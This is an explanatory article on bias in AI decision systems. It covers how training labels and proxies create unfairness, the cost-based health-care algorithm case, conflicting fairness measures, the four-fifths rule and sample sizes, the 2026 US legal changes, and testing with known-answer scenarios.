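# Bias and unfairness in AI decisions: testing with known scenarios and the limits of adding training data

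## How training data makes AI decisions unfair

Employers, banks, hospitals and government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help make decisions about people, such as whom to interview, which benefit claims to investigate and which patients get extra care. Most of these systems learn from records of earlier cases. They can treat some groups worse than others, often because of what the records contain. Researchers call this algorithmic bias or algorithmic discrimination. Most work on the problem concerns protected groups, meaning people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability. The list of characteristics differs between countries. Britain's Equality Act 2010, for example, also covers religion or belief, pregnancy and sexual orientation.

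The law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, illustrates direct discrimination with an employer who rejects a well-qualified applicant because of age or disability. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Developers rarely instruct a system to mark down women or Black applicants, so unfair AI decisions tend to resemble indirect discrimination, and the cause is often the data. The *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), issued by the US Justice Department and other federal agencies, lists unrepresentative datasets, datasets that incorporate historical bias, and correlations between ordinary data and protected characteristics as possible causes.

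Collecting more data, the first remedy that comes to mind, fixes some problems in data but not others. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, describe a class exercise with 37 students who had all taken a machine learning course. Teams had to trace an unfair outcome to its cause. Several answered "biased data" and proposed more comprehensive data collection. Black and colleagues call such answers correct but too broad to act on. Distinguishing the problems that more data fixes from those it doesn't takes some knowledge of how a decision system is built.

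### From past records to a decision

A bank that wants software to decide on loan applications can start from its records of past borrowers. From each record, the developers take inputs and a label. The inputs are facts available on the day of the application, such as income, job, existing debts and postcode. The label is the recorded outcome that the system is to predict, in this case whether the borrower repaid. Training software then adjusts the model, in essence a long formula with many adjustable numbers, until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible across all the records. The trained model turns a new applicant's inputs into a score, such as an 83% chance of repayment. The bank still has to choose a cut-off. This applicant gets the loan if the cut-off is 80%, but not if it is 85%.

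Training rewards a model only for agreeing with the labels, so if the labels are systematically wrong, a model that learns them better reproduces the error more faithfully. The choice of label also determines what kind of question the model can answer. In Black and colleagues' exercise, some members of a team working on organ transplants described the task as deciding who should receive an organ, while others described it as predicting who would receive one at a given hospital. A model trained on past records can answer only the second question.

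A large language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, reaches decisions differently. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of general text, then train it further on examples of the behaviour they prefer. An employer who wants to screen applicants writes a prompt containing the job description, a CV and an instruction, such as to give a score from 1 to 100. The employer does not need a labelled file of past hires. Bias can still enter at each stage. *Sima AIunty* (2026), an audit of caste bias in AI matchmaking, lists three sources of bias, namely associations from the general text, later training that shapes how those associations surface, and cues in the prompt about a person's identity that activate them.

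The first of these stages appears to matter most. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 saved versions of openly available models, from the start of training to the end. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or so, for example one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent, and counted how often a model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. In one small model, this tendency rose most sharply within the first 7% of training on general text, around the time the model acquired basic language skills, and later training changed it little. The tendency was also stronger for stereotypes whose words appeared together more often in the training text. These findings help explain where the associations come from, but the models were modest and the study tested how they assign probabilities to sentences,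 not how they make decisions such as rejecting an applicant. How far the associations affect such decisions remains an open question.

### Where the bias comes in

Six mechanisms cover most cases, and one dataset can easily contain several of them. The least intuitive is past discrimination whose effects are accurately recorded in the data. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of a lender that looks at whether people repaid earlier loans. Discriminatory employers are less likely to hire people with disabilities, and people without a job find it harder to repay. Checking the repayment records against bank statements would reveal no errors, yet a model trained on them would carry the employers' discrimination into lending. Adding more records of the same kind would only measure the disadvantage more precisely.

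A group is underrepresented when it has a smaller share of the training data than of the people the system will decide about. Because training minimises total error, mistakes about a small group add little to the total. If a group supplies 5% of the records, a model that misjudges a fifth of its members loses one percentage point of overall accuracy. Underrepresentation does harm when the link between inputs and outcome differs in the smaller group, because the model then applies the majority's pattern to people it does not fit. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025) cites the heart-disease score from the Framingham Heart Study in the United States, which worked well for white people of European descent but overestimated risk in other populations. The natural response is better data coverage, meaning fuller inclusion of the groups, combinations of groups and situations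 that the system will encounter. This may matter less than its popularity suggests. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) found in experiments that underrepresentation led to less discrimination than the literature commonly assumes.

Label bias occurs when labels are wrong more often, or in a more harmful direction, for one group than for another. It usually arises because developers use a convenient substitute for the outcome they want to predict. For example, a court wants to know who will commit another crime, but nobody has a record of all crimes, so the developers of a risk score use rearrest instead. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes this point about COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates the risk of reoffending. If two people behave identically, the one who lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood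 is more likely to be arrested, so the model learns a difference in policing as if it were a difference in conduct.

Human judgements make risky labels for a similar reason. An employer who trains a model on past hiring decisions teaches it to imitate the people who made them. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested how much damage this can do, using 1,112 real applications to a master's programme, each scored between 4 and 20 by admissions staff. They treated those scores as the truth, then deliberately raised men's scores and lowered women's by a chosen average amount. Models trained on the altered scores picked the top fifth of applicants. As the average shift grew to 2.5 points each way, the share of women among those picked fell to practically zero. The true scores of the applicants picked also fell, because less qualified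 men had displaced better qualified women.

Some labels are missing from training data because nobody observed the outcome. A bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, and an employer knows who did well only among the people it hired. If past loan officers held one group to a higher standard than others, the members who got loans were unusually strong applicants, and their repayment record makes the whole group look more likely to repay than it is. If the officers instead refused nearly everyone in the group, the data contains almost nothing about them. The bank may overestimate or underestimate how likely the group is to repay, and it cannot tell which from the loans it made.

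The last purely data-driven mechanism is feedback, in which a system's decisions shape the records for its next round of training. Suppose two districts have equal crime and every police patrol makes five arrests a month wherever it goes. The police start with six patrols in the first district and four in the second, so the records show 30 arrests against 20. A system trained on arrests rates the first district as riskier. If the police divide their patrols in the same proportion, next month's records again show 30 against 20, which seems to confirm the mistaken rating. If they move two patrols from the second district to the first, the gap widens to 40 against 10. Either way, each month's new data repeats the original error.

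### Proxies, and why deleting the protected characteristic fails

Training data can also make decisions unfair through proxies, which are inputs that reveal group membership without naming it. This is why a bank cannot solve the problem just by removing the column marked "race" or "sex". Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that an address often predicts race fairly well and that a person's choice of words can hint at gender or upbringing. Several weak clues can together predict group membership well. Ceccon and colleagues therefore call deleting the column, known to researchers as "fairness through unawareness", ineffective because the other inputs already contain the deleted information.

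A tester can measure how much information about a protected characteristic remains by training a second model to predict the characteristic from the inputs that are left. Isley and colleagues did this with their applications, after software had turned the essays, CVs, transcripts and reference letters into lists of numbers. They measured the second model's success by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen member of one group as more likely to belong to that group than a randomly chosen member of the other. Guessing gives 50%. The AUC for gender was 99.6% with the original documents, and still 81.3% after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other open signs of gender.

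Language models can guess ethnicity from indirect clues in a CV without any special training. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore without names, ethnicity or gender. They then added short lines on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to make 4,000 variants without changing the qualifications. When language models guessed ethnicity from these CVs, their accuracy ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 out of 1, and the line on languages was nearly enough by itself. The 18 models tested also tended to favour CVs with markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Tan and colleagues based the markers on common stereotypes, so an ordinary CV would probably reveal less. But employers who anonymise applications normally leave these lines in.

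Proxies are also the route by which label bias reaches an individual. Isley and colleagues derived a formula for this. Take one application, rewrite it so that the applicant appears to be a man and then a woman, and compare the two predicted scores. If the bias in the labels depends only on gender, the average gap is

gap = g + 2b × d

Here g is the gap that a model trained on the true scores would show, and b is the number of points by which the labels favour men and penalise women. The last term, d, is how much the rewriting changes the probability, judged from the inputs, that the applicant is male. In the data, d was 0.91, close to its maximum, and g was −0.64, a slight disadvantage for men. If the labels add one point for men and subtract one for women, the gap is therefore about 1.2 points in men's favour. If d were zero, the labels' bias would not add to this gap, but it could still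 do harm in another way. If more women than men have worked in public service, a model trained on labels biased against women may learn to give public service too little weight, even without detecting anyone's gender.

The negative value of g means that a model can be biased even when its labels are right. Isley and colleagues suggest that the inputs left out something relevant to admission that was more common among women, and that the model used signs of gender in its place. They suggest that missing information about applicants' job skills could also explain a well-known case at Amazon, where an internal hiring program penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Most accounts blame biased hiring records instead, and a fix for one cause would do little for the other.

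Many proxies also carry legitimate information, which developers would lose by removing them all. In 2020 the consumer lender Upstart agreed with the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, to an investigation of its lending model, which used educational details such as the name of an applicant's college. Black and colleagues recount that the investigators found a legally relevant difference between Black and white applicants in the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Education may well help predict repayment, so whether to drop such an input depends on how much it improves predictions and how much it contributes to unfairness.

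Whether an input helps also depends on the label. A person's neighbourhood helps to predict rearrest because police make more arrests in some places, but it can mislead a court that wants to know about future crime. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when labels are biased, leaving out an input can make a model more accurate about the outcome that matters. Developers would not see this improvement in their accuracy figures, which compare predictions with the recorded label.

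### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known and clearest case of label bias is a commercial program that US health systems used to find patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) reported on the program. Outsiders can seldom look inside a commercial system, but the researchers had the inputs, the label, the scores and the patients' later health for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

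The program worked much like the bank's. Its inputs were a year of insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. The developers left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year, which they used as a stand-in for medical need. (Many papers also call this kind of label a "proxy", which is a different use of the word from the one above.) Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the scheme automatically. For those above the 55th percentile, the program alerted their doctor, who could enrol them.

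Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia were also worse. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the difference to the label the program was trained to predict, which was medical cost. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year. They had less specialist care and surgery, and more emergency visits and dialysis. All of the patients had insurance, so the researchers looked to other explanations, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons for the lower spending, the program underestimated Black patients' needs because it used cost to measure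 need.

The program would have passed a check against its own label, which was cost. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median). Because the predictions were fair with respect to cost, they were unfair with respect to illness. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) write that the model was "competently predicting the wrong thing".

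Obermeyer and colleagues found that 17.7% of the patients who qualified automatically were Black, and calculated that the share would be 46.5% without the bias. The second figure came from a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, one at a time, until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual later health, which no program can know in advance. Ragnedda and Ruiu instead present the 46.5% as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

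They also trained new models on the same inputs to test the effect of changing the label. The table shows the results for the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label used in training | Black patients' share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
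| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those chosen, a large effect but much smaller than the simulated one. It also made the selection worse at finding the most expensive patients, since the group chosen for illness accounted for less of the total spending.

Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but they corrected little of this bias. Of the people who entered the scheme, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%.

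The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on national data for 3,695,943 patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The national dataset covered more than seventy times as many patients as the hospital's, but it contained the same bias because the additional patients' data had the same kind of label.

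The heads of New York State's financial services and health departments responded at once, writing to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group on 25 October 2019. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, they called on the company to show that the program did not discriminate by race or to stop using it. Government Technology identified the program as Impact Pro.

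Federal rules followed more slowly. In May 2024 the Federal Register (2024) published a rule on discrimination in health programmes with a section on "patient care decision support tools", which include algorithms of this kind. HHS (2026), the US health department, announced in June 2026 that a court had struck down part of the rule, but the judgment concerns gender identity, not race.

### What to ask of a dataset

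People without access to the model can still ask who recorded the labels it was trained on. A supervisor's rating or a past hiring decision reflects the judgement of the person who made it. Even a fraud finding depends on investigators' choices, because they find fraud only in the claims they open. If they opened 10% of one group's claims and 2% of another's, the labels would show more fraud in the first group even if the two groups were equally honest. It is therefore useful to ask what share of each group was examined, as well as what share had a bad outcome.

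The next step is to establish why the record exists. Insurers log costs to pay bills and police log arrests to process suspects, not to measure need or conduct. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which its developers tried out on models that predict hospital readmission, starts with whether the predicted variable is a suitable stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs. Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend that auditors record who chose the objective and which alternatives they considered. A tester can do a rough version in an hour by writing down what the organisation wants to know and what it actually recorded, then listing every reason the two might differ more for one protected group than for another. For the health-care program, most people would have listed that some patients get less treatment than they need.

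Training data can also lack people or their outcomes. Some people never entered the data because they did not apply, could not get an appointment or live where the organisation had no branch. Others are in the data without an outcome, such as applicants the bank refused. Comparing each group's share of the records with its share of the people the system will decide about can reveal the first gap, provided that the comparison also covers combinations of groups. Older disabled women, for example, can be missing even when the totals for women, disabled people and older people look adequate. Counting the cases without an outcome in each group reveals the second gap. An employer using a language model can seldom make these checks on the general text it was trained on, and has to examine the system's decisions instead.

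## Deciding what counts as a failed test

Before testing a decision system, a team should decide which measure of fairness to use and how large a difference between groups counts as a failure. The same results can look fair by one measure and unfair by another, so a team that picks its measure afterwards can usually find one that its system passes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that COMPAS, a score used to predict reoffending, had rated 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company that sold the score, replied that a high rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both sides had a point, and both were using records from the same Florida county.

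The choice of groups matters just as much. Suppose an employer's system screens 100 applicants from each of four groups and selects 60 younger women, 40 older women, 40 younger men and 60 older men. The selection rate is 50% for women, for men, for younger applicants and for older applicants. A tester who compares sex and age separately finds no gap, although younger women are one and a half times as likely to be selected as older women. If the test plan names the combinations in advance, nobody can dismiss this gap as a pattern found by searching through the results.

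Setting the threshold before testing helps stop a team from changing it to fit the result. A team that has spent a year on a system and gets a ratio of 0.78 will be tempted to argue that 0.75 was always the sensible limit. A usable plan fits on one page and states the groups and combinations to test, the measure, the largest acceptable gap, the number of cases, and what the organisation will do if the system fails.

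### Five measures from one table

Suppose a benefits office uses a system to flag claims for investigation. Later checks establish the truth about every claim, flagged or not, in two groups of 1,000.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims, flagged | 160 | 320 |
| Wrong claims, not flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Correct claims, flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Correct claims, not flagged | 760 | 520 |

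The system predicts whether a claim is wrong. The base rate, meaning the share of people in a group whose claims are actually wrong, is 20% in group A and 40% in group B. The other measures follow from the same counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Claims not flagged ÷ all claims | 80% | 60% |
| True positive rate | Wrong claims flagged ÷ all wrong claims | 80% | 80% |
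| False positive rate | Correct claims flagged ÷ all correct claims | 5% | 13.3% |
| Precision | Wrong claims flagged ÷ all flagged claims | 80% | 80% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision, in this case payment without an investigation. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For group B, it is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. These two measures show a group's loss of jobs, money or services, whatever the cause, and are the only ones here that a tester can calculate without knowing which claims were really wrong. But they cannot separate an unfair gap from a real difference between the groups. A perfect system, which flagged every wrong claim and no others, would also have an impact ratio of 0.75.

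The false positive rate measures the harm to people who did nothing wrong. Group B has fewer correct claims than group A, yet twice as many of its honest claimants face an investigation.

Whether a low true positive rate harms a group depends on what a flag does. In the health-care program that predicted cost, a flag brought extra help, so a low rate meant that sick people went without it. In the benefits office, a missed case costs the office money, and a group with a low rate is treated more leniently.

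Precision measures how strong a flag is as evidence. If precision were 80% in group A and 50% in group B, investigators who trusted every flag equally would treat group B more harshly than the evidence justified.

The false positive rate is usually the natural choice for a system that flags people for something unpleasant. When Amsterdam tested a model for welfare applications, for example, it concentrated on wrongly flagged applicants. The true positive rate is more informative when the system offers help. Calculating either rate requires labels that the tester can trust.

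### Why the measures conflict

The benefits system finds 80% of the wrong claims in both groups, and 80% of its flags are right in both. Honest claimants in group B are nevertheless 2.7 times as likely to be flagged as those in group A. This is not a programming error. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a paper prompted by the dispute over COMPAS, showed that the measures have a fixed relationship:

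false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true positive rate

For group A this gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. For group B it gives 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 13.3%. Only the first factor differs, and it depends entirely on the base rate.

Chouldechova showed that if two groups have different base rates and a yes-or-no classifier has the same precision in both, it cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates. This holds only if the classifier finds some true cases and makes some false flags. Without false flags, precision is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, so all three measures can be equal.

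Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the members of each group who get a particular score, the share for whom the outcome is true equals that score. Of the people in group A with a score of 30%, 30% have wrong claims, and likewise in group B.
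- Balance for the positive class: people for whom the outcome is true have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people for whom the outcome is false have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the inputs allow perfect prediction, meaning that people with identical inputs always have the same outcome. The proof takes a few lines. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its true cases and x the average score of everyone else in it. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

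p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore x = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when y is 1 and x is 0. Every true case then scores 100% and everyone else scores zero, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions nearly hold, base rates must be nearly equal or prediction nearly perfect. Allowing a small tolerance on each condition therefore does not remove the conflict.

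A system can still become better for everyone, even though these theorems rule out meeting all the criteria at once. If the benefits office raises its model's precision to 90% in both groups while the true positive rate stays at 80%, the false positive rates fall to 2.2% and 5.9%. The second is still 2.7 times the first, because the base rates fix that ratio, but the gap shrinks from 8.3 percentage points to 3.7, and about 44 fewer honest people in group B face an investigation.

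The office could also equalise the false positive rates by flagging about 67 more honest people in group A, but this would cut precision there to 60% and do nothing for group B. This worse system would pass a test based only on the gap between the rates, so it makes sense to limit each group's error rate as well.

A vendor who cites the theorems to excuse a gap should also have to show that the base rates are real. Base rates are calculated from labels, and uneven investigation could account for part of the difference between 20% and 40%. In that case the true positive rate, false positive rate and precision would be wrong too. When the labels are in doubt, selection rates are safer evidence, although they are less informative.

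### The four-fifths rule

The best-known pass mark for selection rates comes from American employment law. In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the selection process puts a group at a disadvantage. The main enforcement agency voted in December 2026 to withdraw these standards, but the calculation is still common in audits. The hiring-assessment vendor pymetrics, for instance, used it as a pass mark for its own models.

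Take an employer that selects 120 of 200 men and 45 of 100 women. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, and the impact ratio is 0.75, so the process fails. The next step is to check whether chance could explain the gap. If sex made no difference, the best estimate of everyone's selection rate would be the overall one, 165 out of 300, or 55%. The test divides the observed gap by its standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

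z = (0.60 − 0.45) ÷ √[0.55 × 0.45 × (1/200 + 1/100)] ≈ 2.46

By convention, a result is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5% of the time when there is no real difference. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 1.4% of the time, so the process fails on both counts.

The ratio and the significance test often give different results. An employer that selects 12 of 20 men and 4 of 10 women fails on the ratio, which is 0.67, but z is only about 1.0, too low to be significant. Selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.83, which passes. The opposite can happen with large numbers. A firm that selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.90, although z is about 7 and 500 fewer women were selected. The Guidelines allowed for both cases. A smaller difference could still count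 as adverse impact if it was significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one might not count if it was based on small numbers and was not statistically significant.

The ratio also depends on which decision the tester counts. If a fraud system flags 2% of one group and 8% of another for investigation, then 98% and 92% are not flagged, and the impact ratio for that outcome is 0.94, which passes comfortably. But people in the second group are four times as likely to be investigated. When the unfavourable decision is rare, its rate belongs in the test plan too.

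Under the Guidelines, the agencies looked first at the result of the whole recruitment process. If that showed no adverse impact, they would not usually ask employers to examine each stage. An AI screen that rejected too many women could go unnoticed if interviewers later favoured the women who remained. Someone testing the screen needs the selection rates from that stage, before interviewers make their choices.

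### How many cases a test needs

A test can miss a real gap because it has too few cases. Its power is the probability that it will detect a gap of a given size if one exists, and testers often aim for 80%. For two equal groups with selection rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 is the usual cut-off for significance, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. To detect the difference between 50% and 45%, a tester needs 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 people in each group. With 100 in each group, the test would detect this gap only about one time in nine. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so larger gaps need far fewer. About 170 per group is enough to detect the difference between 60% and 45%.

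Each error rate is calculated from only some of the cases. The true positive rate, for example, uses only people who actually have the outcome the system is meant to predict. If a tester needs 1,560 such people from one group and the base rate in that group is 20%, the sample must contain about 7,800 people from the group. Someone must also find out the actual outcome for all of them, including those the system did not flag, and this is often the most expensive part of the test.

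"No significant difference" is weak evidence of fairness when a test is small. If a system selects 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, the 95% confidence interval, a range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data, still runs from about 14 percentage points in favour of men to 14 in favour of women. A stricter approach is to set the largest acceptable gap, say five points in either direction, and pass the system only if the whole interval falls within that limit. A small sample then makes the system less likely to pass, which gives the vendor a reason to provide more cases.

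### Small groups and many comparisons

Some groups will never have 1,560 cases. A small employer may see ten applicants a year who use a wheelchair, and looking at combinations of characteristics makes the groups even smaller. The formula for z is unreliable with so few cases. Exact tests, such as Fisher's, can replace it, but they don't make up for the lack of data. If a system wrongly flags none of 30 people, its true rate of wrong flags could still be nearly 10%.

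The Guidelines suggested looking at results over a longer period, or at the same procedure's results in similar circumstances elsewhere. A vendor with many customers is well placed to do this, though combined results can hide one employer whose use of the tool is harmful. Testers can also write extra cases for the small group, which shows how the system treats those cases but not how often similar ones will come up. Whatever the method, the report should give the group's raw counts, because readers can easily mistake a blank row for a row with no problem.

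Testing many groups creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons on a perfectly fair system, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With this correction, the result of 2.46 in the hiring example would remain significant with three comparisons but not with four.

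This correction makes real discrimination harder to detect. With 20 comparisons, the number of cases needed to detect a difference between rates of 50% and 45% rises from 1,560 to nearly 3,000 per group, so a vendor could make a failed test less likely by adding comparisons. It is better to name a few main comparisons in the plan, based on what is known about the data and the likely harm, and to treat any other gap as a lead to test again on new cases. Where missing a real harm would be much worse than a false alarm, the plan can also allow more than a 5% chance of a false alarm.

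### What the law requires in late 2026

Statistical results do not settle whether a system is lawful. Under Britain's Equality Act, an employer can justify direct discrimination only if it concerns age and the employer has a good enough reason. An employer can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

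American lawyers call the corresponding ideas disparate treatment and disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact case. The person complaining must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer does, the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. A poor impact ratio therefore helps with the first step but doesn't decide the case.

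Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. A 2025 executive order told them to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, stopped investigating disparate-impact claims, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

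On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, declared the Guidelines unconstitutional. The department had signed the joint statement warning about biased data two years earlier. The Office argued that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. In its view, an employer need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and statistics matter only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination.

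The EEOC acted on the opinion six months later by approving a final rule that withdrew the Uniform Guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* gives the vote as 2–1, on 8 December, and notes that liability for disparate impact under Title VII remains. Only Congress or the courts can change that statute. Crowell & Moring likewise advise that the June opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns employers not to treat the opinion as permission to stop monitoring.

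American law also gives employers a reason to test a system before they use it on real applicants. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, saw that white candidates had done better, and threw out the results. The Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. The Court added that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. An employer has more freedom to act on a gap it finds during development than on one it finds after ranking real people.

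New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a bias calculation but sets no pass mark. An employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary with impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median. The required audit does not cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 may keep using the tool under this law, but the ratio would be useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue.

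*Mobley v. Workday* is the most closely watched private case, against a company whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023 after more than 100 rejections, some within minutes of applying (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). According to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's tools in the relevant period. Judge Rita Lin has preliminarily approved a collective action over alleged age discrimination. According to an order quoted by People of Color in Tech (2026), the applicants were alike because they allegedly had to compete "on unequal footing due to Workday's discriminatory AI recommendations".

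Several rulings in 2026 went against Workday. HR Dive reported that Lin rejected its argument that federal age law does not protect job applicants. On 22 June she allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims. These rulings concern which claims can proceed, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated. The June opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel expressly leaves age aside, so it does little to help Workday on the age claims.

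Workday denies the allegations. *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) quotes its statement that the technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits" and that the company rigorously tests its products. The claim about qualifications answers a charge of direct discrimination better than one of indirect discrimination, because a qualification can be a proxy for a protected trait. The claim about testing is hard for outsiders to check. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that on 29 May a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it. A customer who wants to see a vendor's test results should therefore have the contract guarantee access before testing starts.

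## Testing with scenarios whose right answer is known

A known-answer scenario is a written test case whose correct decision the testers fixed before running the system on it, such as an invented benefit claim that the rules clearly require the office to pay. Testing with these scenarios first is cheaper than starting by measuring error rates on thousands of real people. A set of them, which software engineers call a test suite, takes little time to run and can include people who rarely appear in the records.

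### Writing and running the cases

The testers begin by listing the situations the system will handle, which they can find in the rules, the application form, past complaints and successful appeals. They turn each situation into one or more test cases in the same format as real work, so if applicants send photographed payslips, the test cases need photographed payslips too. Before running the system, the testers write the correct decision and the reason for it next to each case.

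The log of each run should contain the exact input, the version of the system, its decision and the correct decision. Some failures are caused by mistakes in the answer key. A second person should approve any correction to the key, because a team under pressure can turn a failure into a pass by editing the answer.

The team reruns the whole suite after every change, including a reworded prompt, a new cut-off or an amended rule, because fixing one case can break another. Scheduling regular runs also makes sense, because a vendor may update a hosted language model without the customer doing anything.

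Language models can give different answers to the same input. If a model gets a case right 90% of the time, a single run will miss the problem nine times out of ten, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Few teams can run every case that many times, but it is worth running borderline cases several times.

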